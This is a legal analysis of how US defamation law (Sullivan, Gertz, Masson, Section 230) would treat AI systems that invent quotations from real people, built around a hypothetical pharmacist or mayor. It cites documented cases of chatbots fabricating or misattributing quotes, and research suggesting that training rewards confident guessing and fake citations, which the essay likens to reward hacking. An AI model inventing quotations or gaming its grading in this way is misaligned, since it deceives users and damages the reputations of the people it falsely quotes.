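# Legal fault standards for AI-fabricated quotations of real people

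## How an AI invents a quotation and what the law asks

A fabricated quotation attributes to a named real person words that the person never said or wrote. Writers have invented quotations for centuries, and defamation law, which provides a remedy for false statements that damage a reputation, has established ways of dealing with them. AI systems now fabricate quotations too, usually without anyone intending it, and the established methods are poorly suited to these cases.

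Suppose someone asks an AI search service about medication errors at a local hospital. The answer reads like a short news summary and quotes Dana Ruiz, a pharmacist at the hospital, as telling the local paper, "We knew the doses were wrong and said nothing." Ruiz and the paper are real, but Ruiz never gave the paper an interview and never said or wrote those words to anyone. Nobody at the developer (the company that builds the model or offers the product) wrote the sentence, asked for it or saw it before the user did.

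If Ruiz were the town's elected mayor instead of a pharmacist, the sentence would be just as false and would probably do more damage, but Ruiz would have a much harder case in the United States.

### Where the words come from

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. It writes by repeatedly picking a likely word and adding it to the text. News stories often give a person's name and job, then "told the paper", then a quotation typical of such a person in such a story. A model that has learned this pattern can complete it for any name. A journalist who uses quotation marks is expected to have notes or a recording of the words. A model generates a quotation the same way it generates other text, and nothing in that process checks that the person said those words unless a developer adds a check.

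That explains how a false quotation is possible. It doesn't explain why the user so often gets one in place of an admission that no interview turned up. The best account of this is statistical. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start with the first stage of training, in which a model learns the general distribution of language, and show that it leads to false output even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their argument compares generating valid statements with the easier job of sorting a mixed pile, half valid and half not. Any model can serve as a sorter (count a statement as valid if the model assigns it a high enough probability), so whatever makes the sorting hard makes the generating hard as well. The result is a lower bound:

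err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the share of statements the model misclassifies when it sorts valid ones from false ones. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and is normally small after this stage.

Their standard example is birthdays. Nothing about a name predicts the date, and each person has 364 wrong dates to one right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Extending this to interviews is an inference, but it seems a natural one. What a particular pharmacist told a particular paper is about as arbitrary as a birthday, the training text will contain it once if at all, and the things a pharmacist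 might plausibly have said outnumber the things actually said by far more than 364 to one. When the researchers asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different, specific and plausible title, and all three were wrong.

Later training could in principle correct this by rewarding "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring works against it. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) suggests that the grading of answers during training may have a related problem. An invented reference looks as well supported as a real one to a grader who doesn't check, and checking takes enough work that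 most training pipelines leave it out. The paper cites invention rates of 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4, both now old models. Newer models invent references less often but still do it. A fabricated quotation is probably harder to catch than a fabricated reference, because a reference can be looked up in a catalogue, while establishing that an interview never took place may require asking the person quoted.

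Connecting the model to a search engine helps because it adds the real article, if one exists, to the text the model works from. The model still generates its output word by word, so exact copying is very likely but not guaranteed. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models by giving them passages from medical guidelines, asking 222 clinical questions, and instructing them to attach a short word-for-word quotation to every claim. An ordinary program then compared each quotation with the section it cited, allowing for formatting differences and marked omissions. Eleven models had match rates of 94.5% to 100%, while three smaller ones had rates of only 66% to 79%. The researchers call their set-up close to a best case, since the passages were known to contain the answers. A match also confirms only that the words appear in the document, so for a news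 quotation it does not establish who spoke them.

Conditions in ordinary use are looser. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) puts the share of answers with a significant problem at 45% of more than 3,000. That figure covers faults of every sort, from poor sourcing to missing context, and it describes the assistants of mid-2025. For present purposes the examples are more useful than the total:

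- Perplexity, on a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, produced quotations from the Unite union and the city council that appear in none of the sources it cited. One stood under the heading "Key quotes".
- ChatGPT put the phrase "stupid trade war" in the mouth of Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, whose actual words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." The evaluator's guess was that news outlets had paraphrased Trudeau and the paraphrase had acquired quotation marks.
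- ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark that Ukraine's economy minister had made, although the source it cited named the right speaker.

Ruiz's case is like the Birmingham one in that no real statement lay behind the quotation. The Trudeau example is harder for a court because the speaker did say something, and the dispute is over how far the published version departs from it.

### What Ruiz would have to prove

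Defamation in the United States is mostly state law, but its basic elements vary little between states. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists four things a claimant must prove: the defendant published a statement to a third party, it was a false statement of fact about the claimant, the defendant was at fault to the degree the law requires, and the claimant's reputation suffered.

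If the law treats the developer as the speaker, delivering the answer to a single user may be enough to count as publication. Falsity is hard-fought in many libel suits, but it is seldom in dispute when a machine has made something up. The statement must also be about the claimant, which a quotation makes unusually easy to show because it comes with a name attached. The invented sentence can cause harm because it reads as a confession. A reader may question who is accusing a hospital and why, but has little reason to question what appears to be Ruiz's own admission.

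Two of the elements are hard to prove. One is that the user would have taken the output as a statement of fact, despite the warnings that developers attach to their products. This was a main ground on which OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia court in 2025. The other is fault, which the law firm Quinn Emanuel regards as the largest obstacle for claimants in AI cases.

The closest reported parallel to Ruiz is a lawsuit the news agency ANI filed against OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. ANI alleged, among other things, that ChatGPT had attributed to it an interview or podcast with a political figure that never took place. The case was still pending in February 2026. Because ANI is the supposed publisher of the interview, not the person supposedly interviewed, even a judgment would answer only part of Ruiz's question.

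### From strict liability to actual malice

Fault, in this area, is the blameworthy state of mind or carelessness that a claimant must prove about the defendant. Under strict liability, the claimant need not prove any fault, so a newspaper that checked everything and was still wrong must pay. Under a negligence rule, the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take the care a reasonable person or company would have taken. Actual malice, the most demanding standard, means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Reckless disregard means publishing despite actually having serious doubts about the statement's truth. Despite its name, actual malice does not require spite.

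The old common law of libel imposed strict liability and presumed harm from publication. The U.S. Supreme Court began to dismantle this in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). The *Times* had printed a civil rights advertisement with several errors, such as saying that Martin Luther King had been arrested seven times rather than four. L. B. Sullivan, an elected commissioner of Montgomery, Alabama, who supervised the police, sued although the advertisement did not mention him, and a jury awarded the full $500,000 he asked for. The Court reversed, reasoning that if critics of officials must guarantee every fact, they will hold back even true criticism for fear that they cannot prove it. It held that a public official cannot recover damages for a falsehood about official conduct without proving actual malice with "convincing clarity".

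For AI, the most important part of the opinion is how it applies this rule to the evidence. The newspaper's own files held stories that contradicted the advertisement, but nobody had checked them. The Court held that having those stories on file did not mean the *Times* "knew" the advertisement was false. The people responsible for publishing it had to have the required state of mind, and their failure to check was negligence at most.

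Ten years later, in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the Supreme Court considered private figures, meaning claimants who are neither public officials nor public figures. Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a youth killed by a policeman. A magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, called him a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter" and implied that he had a criminal record. The magazine's managing editor had made no effort to verify any of this. The lower courts applied the actual malice test because the subject was of public interest, and held that Gertz had not met it, since failure to investigate is not enough on its own. The Supreme Court disagreed about the test and, by five votes to four, set different rules for private figures.

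States may choose the standard of fault for a private figure's claim, so long as they do not impose liability without fault. Most have chosen negligence. A claimant who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, but not presumed damages (money for harm that the law assumes) or punitive damages (money to punish), both of which require actual malice. The Court read actual injury broadly to include damage to standing in the community, humiliation and mental anguish. The claimant must bring evidence of these harms, but the evidence need not give them a dollar value.

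Apart from officials, *Gertz* recognises two kinds of public figure. Some people are so famous that they are public figures for all purposes. More commonly, people step into a particular controversy and become public figures for that controversy only. The Court requires public plaintiffs to prove more than private plaintiffs because they can usually reach an audience to answer a falsehood and have mostly chosen the exposure.

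### A quotation nobody composed

Most claimants who have to prove actual malice fail. But if a human reporter had made up the interview with Mayor Ruiz, the proof would be nearly automatic, because a person who invents an interview knows that it did not happen. The American rules on false quotations developed around human writers like this. In the leading case, *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the journalist had interviewed the speaker at length and had recordings, so a court could ask how far the published words strayed from what was said and whether the writer realised it.

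When an AI system invents a quotation, the result is as false and harmful as if a person had invented it, but there is no writer who knew it was invented. Quinn Emanuel calls it implausible that a probabilistic model "knew" whether its next word was true, and asks how a company could know of a false statement it did not know the model would generate. *Sullivan* makes the claimant's position worse. A developer's search index may hold every issue of the local paper, and so good evidence that no interview ever ran, but under *Sullivan*'s reasoning about the *Times*' files, holding that evidence is not the same as someone at the company knowing it.

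Developers do know in general that their models generate plausible falsehoods about real people. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* has four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI. The open question is whether knowing that some sentences will be false can amount to fault for a particular false sentence. In negligence law it often can, since companies are often held responsible for harm that was predictable overall but not in the particular instance. Actual malice, however, concerns a belief about a particular statement, so extending it to cover an error rate would be a real change.

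AI-fabricated quotations give new relevance to Justice White's dissent in *Gertz*, which objected that a publisher who prints a falsehood is never truly without fault, because nobody obliged the publisher to print it. The majority rejected this argument to protect the press from self-censorship. It is debatable how well that reasoning applies to a company whose product generates text on request, and the majority wrote throughout about publishers and broadcasters. The majority also limited its holding to statements whose danger to reputation is apparent, and left open the case of words that would not have warned a reasonably prudent editor. No editor read the words attributed to Ruiz, though they would have alarmed any editor who had.

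### The pharmacist and the mayor

Ruiz the pharmacist looks like a private figure. The U.S. Supreme Court gave weight to Gertz never having discussed the litigation with the press or been quoted as doing so. Ruiz has not spoken to the press either, since the only interview attributed to Ruiz was fabricated. The developer could not rely on the argument that the answer itself placed Ruiz in the middle of a public controversy. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), where a senator had mocked a scientist's federal research grants, the U.S. Supreme Court held that defendants cannot create their own defence by making the claimant a public figure. Ruiz would therefore usually need to prove negligence, and would then recover for whatever injury the evidence supports.

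Slightly different facts could change this conclusion. If Ruiz had been campaigning publicly about dosing at the hospital, a court might treat Ruiz as a public figure on that one subject. If the city owned the hospital, Ruiz would be a government employee, and *Sullivan* expressly left open how far down the ranks the term "public official" applies. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary staff pharmacist, but a developer's lawyers would raise the issue.

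Mayor Ruiz is an elected official, as Sullivan was, so the actual malice standard applies. It covers anything that might touch on an official's fitness for office, and keeping quiet about a known danger to patients plainly does, even if hospital doses are no part of a mayor's job. The mayor must therefore show, by clear and convincing evidence, that responsible people at the developer knew this quotation was false or seriously doubted it. If nobody there had ever seen it, the claim fails, however careless the company was. The mayor's best chance is probably to show that someone told the developer this particular output was false and that the same answer then appeared again.

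This result is harsh, and the reasons for it are weaker here than they were in 1974. A mayor can call a press conference to rebut a newspaper story, but it is much harder to rebut an AI answer that appears on one person's screen, may differ for the next person, and may never reach the mayor. Public officials accept scrutiny from critics, but no critic was involved here. Even so, the current rule depends on who the claimant is, and a careful lawyer should assume that it applies until a court decides otherwise.

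A lawyer with either version of Ruiz's file would first ask whether the words count as a false and damaging statement of fact. The next step is to choose a defendant, which may be the developer or a republisher, meaning someone who passed the words on, as journalists and book authors have already done with quotations an AI made up. The lawyer would then consider whether the evidence could prove the required level of fault, which is negligence for the pharmacist and actual malice for the mayor. If neither looks provable, the lawyer might argue that the model is a defective product, a claim that may depend less on anyone's state of mind. A claimant with a reputation in Germany or elsewhere in the European Union, or in England, Australia or Canada, should also look at the law there, where some of the rules are stricter than the American constitution allows. A developer has to consider the same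 questions before any claim arrives, and decide which checks, warnings and correction procedures each standard calls for.

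## Testing whether the invented words are false and harmful

Before arguing about fault, Ruiz's lawyer has to show that the sentence in the AI answer is false under defamation law and damages Ruiz's reputation. For a quotation, a court first compares the published words with what the person actually said, and decides whether a reasonable reader would take the published words as an exact quotation. It then considers whether the difference materially changes the meaning, and finally whether the published version would make others think less of the person.

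The test does not depend on a human having composed the words. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the common law has never required a libel defendant to have written or spoken the defamatory words in person. But American courts developed the test mainly in disputes involving reporters and magazines, and parts of it make most sense when someone has at least met the person quoted.

### Masson and the forty hours of tape

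The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, lost his job as projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives after criticizing Freudian psychology in a 1981 lecture. Janet Malcolm interviewed him for a two-part profile that *The New Yorker* published in December 1983. Long passages appeared in quotation marks and made him look terrible. One reviewer of the book version wrote that he came across as a "grandiose egotist" and stressed that the portrait came from his own words. Masson sued for libel. Both sides accepted that he was a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice.

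Malcolm had more than 40 hours of recordings. Some of the passages Masson first complained about were on the tapes in nearly the same words, and those dropped out of the case. Six remained. Malcolm said that she and Masson had also talked while walking, while driving and when the recorder was broken, and that she had typed up her notes of these conversations and thrown away the originals. Masson denied that she had taken any notes.

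The case reached the Supreme Court on summary judgment, where a judge decides whether the evidence could support a verdict and must read it in favour of the side opposing the motion. The Court therefore assumed that Masson had not said the words and that Malcolm had altered his statements knowingly or recklessly. It thought a jury could find this because Malcolm had the tapes and no urgent deadline, had told the magazine's editor that every quotation came from the recordings, and had given inconsistent accounts of the unrecorded talks. The remaining legal question was whether knowingly changing someone's words inside quotation marks automatically makes the result a knowing falsehood.

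In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the plaintiff argued that any change to a speaker's words beyond correcting grammar or syntax made a quotation false. The Supreme Court rejected this rule. A reporter working from notes has to reconstruct speech, and even a reporter with a tape must add punctuation and cut rambling. Judges could separate such edits from other changes only by looking at the meaning, and defamation law does not compensate a speaker whose meaning is unchanged.

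The lower courts had erred in the other direction. The federal appeals court had protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said, a phrase it took from cases about an ambiguous government report and a review of loudspeakers. The Supreme Court answered that a writer who uses quotation marks tells readers that the words are not an interpretation. Under the appeals court's rule, journalists could attribute invented statements to their subjects, and readers would have no reason to trust a quotation.

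The Court adopted a rule between these two, usually called the material change test. A deliberate alteration counts as knowing falsity only if it materially changes the meaning, including what the manner of speaking, or the mere fact of saying such a thing, conveys about the speaker. The Court took this from the older doctrine of substantial truth, under which a statement is not false unless it would affect the reader differently from the truth. Lessner's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1990), a law review comment written before the ruling, had already favoured substantial over literal falsity because a literal rule would make journalists guarantee every word. The *Masson* case concerned a public figure, but the doctrine belongs to ordinary libel law, so it probably applies to Ruiz the pharmacist as well as Ruiz the mayor.

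Two juries later heard the case. *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 1993) records one jury's findings, and *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (9th Cir. 1996) records the other's.

| Published passage | What the tapes held | Supreme Court, 1991 | Jury, 1993 | Jury, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Intellectual gigolo" | Masson said senior analysts thought him too junior to be seen with | Material change; state law decides whether it defames | False and defamatory | Masson failed to prove it false |
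| "Sex, women, fun" (plans for Freud's house) | Talk of great parties there, and of passing women on to another analyst | A closer question, but one for a jury | False and defamatory; Malcolm knew or was reckless | Masson failed to prove it false |
| "It sounded better" (a change of name) | Masson "just liked" the old family name | No material change | Out of the case | Out of the case |
| "I don't know why I put it in" (a jibe at psychoanalysis) | Masson said he put it in because it was true | Material change | False and defamatory | Not defamatory |
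| "Greatest analyst who ever lived" | Nothing with that substance or tone | Material change | False and defamatory | Masson failed to prove it false |
| "He had the wrong man" | The same reply, to a fuller request | Material change | False and defamatory; Malcolm knew or was reckless | No knowledge or recklessness |

The last row is probably the most useful for AI, because Malcolm added almost nothing. Masson had described a senior colleague, Kurt Eissler, asking him to keep quiet about his dismissal because silence was honourable, and because he would save face and might get his job back. Malcolm left out the personal benefits, so Masson seemed to be boasting that he was unfit to do the honourable thing. A model that shortens a real quotation could cause the same harm using only words the speaker said.

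Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, thought the test should be simpler than the majority made it. In his view, a writer who puts words in quotation marks asserts that the person said them, and a writer who knows otherwise has published a known falsehood. The remaining issue is whether the words are libellous, which is normally for a jury. White thought a judge could dismiss a claim over a false report that Masson said he wore contact lenses, because it would not harm his reputation. He objected that under the majority's rule "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". White would have sent all six passages to a jury.

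I doubt the disagreement would change many results for invented quotations, since a damaging invention fails under both approaches. But the case's history shows how unpredictable the test is in practice. The 1993 jury could not agree on damages, and the judge ordered a new trial. The *Los Angeles Times' New Yorker Writer Back in Court for Libel Retrial (1994)* reported that, at the second trial, Malcolm acknowledged rearranging Masson's speech and denied inventing any of it. That jury found for her on every passage, almost eleven years after the profile appeared.

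### Would a reader take it as the person's own words?

Not every sentence in quotation marks purports to be a real statement. The U.S. Supreme Court cited a California case, *Baker v. Los Angeles Herald Examiner* (1986), in which a television reviewer printed an imaginary conversation between a station executive and a producer. No reasonable reader would have thought the executive had said those lines. A label such as "historical fiction", or a note that the author has recreated the dialogue from memory, can also show readers that the quotations may not be the speaker's actual words. Malcolm's profile gave readers no such clue, and it appeared in a magazine with a reputation for scrupulous accuracy.

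For an AI product, the setting probably matters more than the model. If a user asks a chatbot for a comic sketch about the mayor, any reader knows the chatbot wrote the lines. The answer about Ruiz is at the other extreme, because it looks like a news summary and names the paper that supposedly published the interview. The developer will cite its warning to users, as OpenAI did in *Walters*. But a general warning seems a weaker defense for a quotation than for a summary, since a reader who expects some mistakes may still assume that words in quotation marks came from a real source.

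### Two ways a quotation does harm

The Court described two ways a fabricated quotation can injure the supposed speaker. It may attribute a false factual assertion to them, as when a writer invents an official's admission of a serious criminal conviction. Or it may suggest an unpleasant trait or attitude, whether or not the assertion is true. The Court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a reporter had made that up, Lennon might have had a claim even if the Beatles were more popular. Similarly, Masson's claim did not depend on whether he was the greatest analyst who ever lived, because the harm lay in his appearing to say so.

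The Court added that an apparent confession can do more damage than an accusation. New York's highest court had made a similar point in *Ben-Oliel v. Press Publishing Co.* (1929), which Lessner quotes. A newspaper can libel a physician by calling the physician a quack or by printing a statement under the physician's name that makes the physician look incompetent to the profession. The same reasoning easily extends to a pharmacist.

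A defendant may argue that the rest of the publication had already ruined the claimant's reputation. The appeals court accepted a version of this argument against Masson, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require courts to accept it and left the question to state law. In California, a single sentence in a much longer text can support a libel suit.

### Altered words, paraphrases and pure invention

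The material change test works best on altered words, because a court can compare the published version with the original.

It also fairly clearly rules out a claim over an accurate paraphrase put in quotation marks. Suppose Ruiz had told the paper, "We were aware of the dosing problem for weeks and didn't report it." An AI answer that turned this into "We knew the doses were wrong and said nothing" would misquote Ruiz but keep the meaning, so the claim would fail. ChatGPT's version of Justin Trudeau's remark about the trade war looks like a similar case. The speaker may fairly resent the quotation marks, but defamation law offers no remedy for them alone.

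A wholly invented quotation is harder to test for falsity because there are no original words to compare it with. Masson raised this problem on appeal from the second verdict. Malcolm had written that he spoke three of the quotations at a breakfast in New York in May 1983. Masson argued that if he had not said those words there, the jury should have treated them as false without looking for a material change. The trial judge had told jurors that Masson must prove both that he did not make the statement and that "any words you find he did speak" had been altered in a way that changed their meaning. The Ninth Circuit upheld the instruction, reading the second requirement as applying only if the jury found that Masson had said something. On that reading, a claimant who proves that a quotation was wholly invented can move directly to whether it harmed their reputation.

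Masson's lawyer saw the instruction differently. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Jury finds New Yorker writer acted without actual malice* (1994), the lawyer complained that Masson had been left to prove he had not said something similar on other occasions. The worry is reasonable, because the Supreme Court had compared "sex, women, fun" with remarks from another part of the interview and called the question closer because of them. A developer sued over a quotation with no source has good reason to search the claimant's past for one. If Ruiz once wrote in an online forum that dosing errors at the hospital go unreported, the developer might say that the invented interview captured the gist. Accepting that argument looks too generous to the developer, because the answer also invents the occasion, and confessing to a newspaper is a different act from complaining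 to colleagues.

The developer could also compare the quotation with what happened. If the doses were wrong and Ruiz knew and kept quiet, the quotation's most damaging assertion is true, so it fails the falsity test even though the interview was invented. Ruiz could then complain only of appearing to have admitted it, which may add little harm, and some readers would think better of a person who owned up.

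One of the Court's reasons for tolerating altered quotations fits AI poorly. The Court wanted to protect reporters who must turn speech into print, and Justice White replied that a reporter with a tape doesn't have that difficulty. A search system with the article in its working text is like that reporter, and a model with no source has no speech to reconstruct. The developer can still rely on the Court's other reason, that without a change in meaning there is no injury to compensate, because it applies whether a person or a machine produced the words.

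Ruiz is in a better position to prove falsity than Masson was. In *Masson*, the claimant had to prove falsity, and Malcolm could testify that she had heard him say the words. Nobody at the developer can testify to hearing Ruiz say the invented words, so a sworn denial and the paper's archive may be enough.

### When the invented words are harmless

A person falsely quoted may have a libel claim even if the invented words are bland or flattering, provided the act of speaking is itself discreditable. In the California Court of Appeal's *Selleck v. Globe International, Inc.* (1985), a weekly magazine ran an article headed "Tom Selleck's love secrets—By His Father", with remarks attributed to the actor's father, Robert Selleck, who said he had never given the magazine an interview. The court found most of the remarks innocuous. But it held that the article as a whole, including the headline and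 a caption that read "His Father Reveals All", was libellous on its face because it suggested that a father had betrayed his son's confidences, perhaps for money. Robert Selleck therefore did not have to plead financial loss.

If the words are not defamatory even in that indirect way, the main alternative in the United States is false light, a privacy claim for publicity that misrepresents a person. SeltzerWiki's *False Light and Publicity* gives the standard test from the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American case law. The false impression must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and the defendant must have acted with actual malice.

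The fault requirement goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967). In 1952 three escaped convicts held James Hill's family hostage for 19 hours, treated them courteously and left them unharmed. *Life* magazine later presented a violent Broadway thriller as a re-enactment of the family's ordeal. It showed the Hills as heroes, so the case had little to do with reputation. The Court noted that in such cases the false material "might even be laudatory", but it held that Hill could not recover without proof of knowing or reckless falsehood, because the play was a matter of public interest. It rejected negligence as too uncertain a standard, especially where a publisher could not tell from the words that they might hurt anyone. *Gertz* later allowed negligence in private libel claims, and in *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing Co.* (1974) the Court left open whether the same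 change should apply to false light claims.

Oddly, Ruiz the pharmacist would usually have to prove only negligence if the invented words were damaging, but might have to prove something close to a lie if they were just embarrassing. The Digital Media Law Project's *False Light* explains that false light, unlike defamation, also requires the defendant to have published the material widely, so an answer shown to a single user would probably not qualify. Several states reject the claim altogether, as the Free Speech Center notes. Where the same facts already support libel, a court may dismiss the false light claim as a duplicate, as happened to Robert Selleck.

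In California, if a statement is damaging only to readers who know some further fact, a libel claimant must prove financial loss. In 1986 the California Supreme Court considered a *National Enquirer* item that linked a man named Fellows romantically with the actress Angie Dickinson. The item was harmless unless the reader knew that he had been married for 18 years. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the court extended the financial-loss requirement to false light, so that claimants could not avoid it by suing for false light instead of libel.

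Claims based on the commercial use of a person's identity involve a different harm. The right of publicity protects control over the commercial use of a name or likeness, and false endorsement, under federal trademark law, covers misleading suggestions that a person backs a product. In *Eastwood v. Superior Court (National Enquirer, Inc.)* (1983), Clint Eastwood brought a publicity claim over a false story about his love life. The magazine argued that it had implied no endorsement and had used his name in a news account, but the California Court of Appeal held that a knowing or reckless fiction presented as true could still be actionable. Eastwood later sued the magazine over an invented interview. *Appellate court upholds Eastwood libel verdict* (1997), from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that a federal appeals court found the magazine had invaded his privacy and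 misappropriated his name and image.

The *Enquirer*'s arguments would be stronger coming from an AI developer, since it did not choose Ruiz's name to sell anything. That would change if a shopping assistant invented a quotation in which Ruiz recommended a brand of pill counter.

### Everyone the sentence may injure

The supposed speaker is the obvious claimant but seldom the only possible one. The person spoken about may also have an ordinary defamation claim if the statement would damage their reputation. Robert Selleck sued over words attributed to him that described his son as ill at ease with women, and the court noted that this could hurt the son's image as a television star.

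The fitness celebrity Richard Simmons sued the *Enquirer* over stories that he was changing gender. The stories' supposed main source had disclaimed the quotations. Simmons lost, and the court ordered him to pay well over $200,000 in legal fees. His co-counsel, in *Ethical Issues in Defamation & False Light Claims* (2022), describes the central problem as whether saying that someone is changing gender, even if false, is defamatory at all.

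The journalist or outlet credited with the interview might also bring a claim, as ANI has in Delhi. Saying that a paper interviewed a pharmacist does it no harm, so the outlet would need to show something worse, such as readers concluding that it fabricates interviews or prints dangerous accusations without checking them. The claim would be more personal if the AI answer had named the reporter, because Ruiz's colleagues might accuse that reporter of inventing the confession.

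### Three versions of the Ruiz quotation

The answer presents the original words, "We knew the doses were wrong and said nothing," as a direct quotation from a named newspaper, but no interview exists. Unless the developer can show that Ruiz knew and kept quiet, the asserted fact is false. The sentence also portrays Ruiz as someone who would leave patients in danger. That harms a pharmacist professionally and damages the public's trust in a mayor, so both should satisfy this part of the test. The word "we" creates more potential claimants, because in a department of four people the other three could plausibly say that readers would identify them. That argument would be much weaker in a large hospital.

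Now suppose the answer has Ruiz say, "I warned the chief pharmacist about the doses, and nothing happened." The quotation reflects well on Ruiz. The chief pharmacist has the stronger claim, because the quotation accuses an identifiable person of ignoring a danger. Ruiz might use the reasoning in *Selleck* to argue that the answer falsely shows an employee taking confidential hospital business to the press. Some employers would hold that against a pharmacist, but many readers would admire it, and a court could reasonably decide for or against Ruiz. The argument would help the mayor little, because voters might expect a mayor to speak out.

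Finally, suppose the words are "Every dose that leaves our pharmacy is checked twice." Nobody would think less of Ruiz from reading this alone. If wrong doses had harmed patients, readers who knew about it might take Ruiz for a liar, but in California a libel claim that depends on such outside knowledge requires proof of financial loss. A false light claim would fail for lack of publicity if only one user saw the answer, and would probably fail anyway because the quotation isn't offensive enough. Ruiz could ask the developer to remove the sentence, but would be unlikely to have a claim worth bringing.

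## Deciding who answers for the quotation

The invented Ruiz quotation goes first from a developer to the user who asked the question. A reporter, an author or anyone with a social media account may then repeat it. In libel law, publishing a statement means communicating it to at least one person other than its subject. The quotation can therefore have several publishers, and Ruiz can choose which of them to sue.

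### One reader is enough

A claimant does not need to show that the statement reached a large audience. The complaint in *Walters v. OpenAI* centred on what ChatGPT told Fred Riehl, a journalist who was asking it about a lawsuit he was covering. *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*, a Volokh Conspiracy post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, reports that the Georgia judge denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss. OpenAI later won on other grounds.

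The quotation counts as published only if someone other than Ruiz read it, so an answer Ruiz gets by asking the AI service about the hospital does not count. Courts presume that somebody read a story in a circulating newspaper, but a chatbot may never give a second person the same sentence. Ruiz's lawyer should start by looking for a colleague or patient who saw the quotation, ideally with a screenshot, and should ask the developer to preserve its logs.

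A Delaware case addressed how much of this a claimant must know at the outset. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over AI answers that accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and Google argued that the complaint failed because it did not identify who had received them. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case. The complaint alleged that two unnamed people had asked Starbuck about things a Google tool had told them, and that the answers had reached a mass audience, which was enough at this stage. Adams added that Delaware does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, only that a reader would have understood it as defamatory. The ruling helps claimants who have not yet seen a developer's records, but it only postpones the problem of identifying recipients. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that identifying the two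 people would probably be a problem later.

A developer may also object that it cannot have published words that no employee chose or saw. But it intends to deliver an answer to whoever asks. Not knowing what the answer contains bears on fault, and it is hard to see why it should stop the delivery from being a publication. In *Libel by Chatbot?*, the retired Texas appeals judge Browning (2026) reaches the same result from older cases about mistakes. In one, a telephone company had to answer for a misprint that turned a car repair shop's Yellow Pages slogan into a crude joke. Browning considers it enough that human error went into the text or the technology that produced it. Google assumed for its motion in *Starbuck* that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that.

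### Section 230 and the word "another"

Suppose Ruiz had found the quotation in a visitor's post on a message board. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, would protect the board's operator and leave the visitor responsible for the post. It prevents courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". Fortune (2025) compares the operator to a telephone company and cites a 1997 case, *Zeran v. America Online*, in which AOL escaped liability for defamatory posts. The court held that AOL kept its protection even after the victim had complained. If Section 230 covered AI answers, telling the developer about a false quotation would not help Ruiz, and the mayor would lose the best route to proving actual malice.

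The developer has to show that the information came from "another" provider. The Act defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Browning argues that a developer whose model composes a sentence fits that definition. He draws on a line of cases that includes *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection when it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. So Google may be protected if it displays a link to an article that falsely calls someone a murderer, but Browning argues that it is not protected if its AI puts together an accusation from text that contains none.

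Most legal writers on the question think Section 230 does not protect AI chatbots. Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who co-wrote the section, agrees, according to Brown in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Gorsuch suggested something similar in 2023 during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, though remarks at oral argument are not binding.

The main opposing argument is that a model only rearranges what other people wrote, so its output still comes from them. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, carries two replies. Volokh says that human speech also rearranges words the speaker has met before, and that nobody thinks this excuses a libel. The other reply is that the argument should fail if the claimant can prove that the false information did not exist until the chatbot produced it. Ruiz can probably prove this with a sworn denial and a search of the paper's archive.

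Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued instead that users should be responsible, because the output depends entirely on what they ask for, GZERO Media reports. This is persuasive when a user works to get a particular result. If someone tells a chatbot to write a damning confession by Dana Ruiz and then posts it as genuine, that person is the obvious defendant. Reason quotes Miers as finding it hard to justify holding the company liable when users deliberately defeat reasonable safeguards. It also cites a suggestion by the law professor Eric Goldman that courts might come to treat model and user as "co-creators". Neither idea helps the developer much here, because the user asked about medication errors at a hospital and contributed no part of the quotation.

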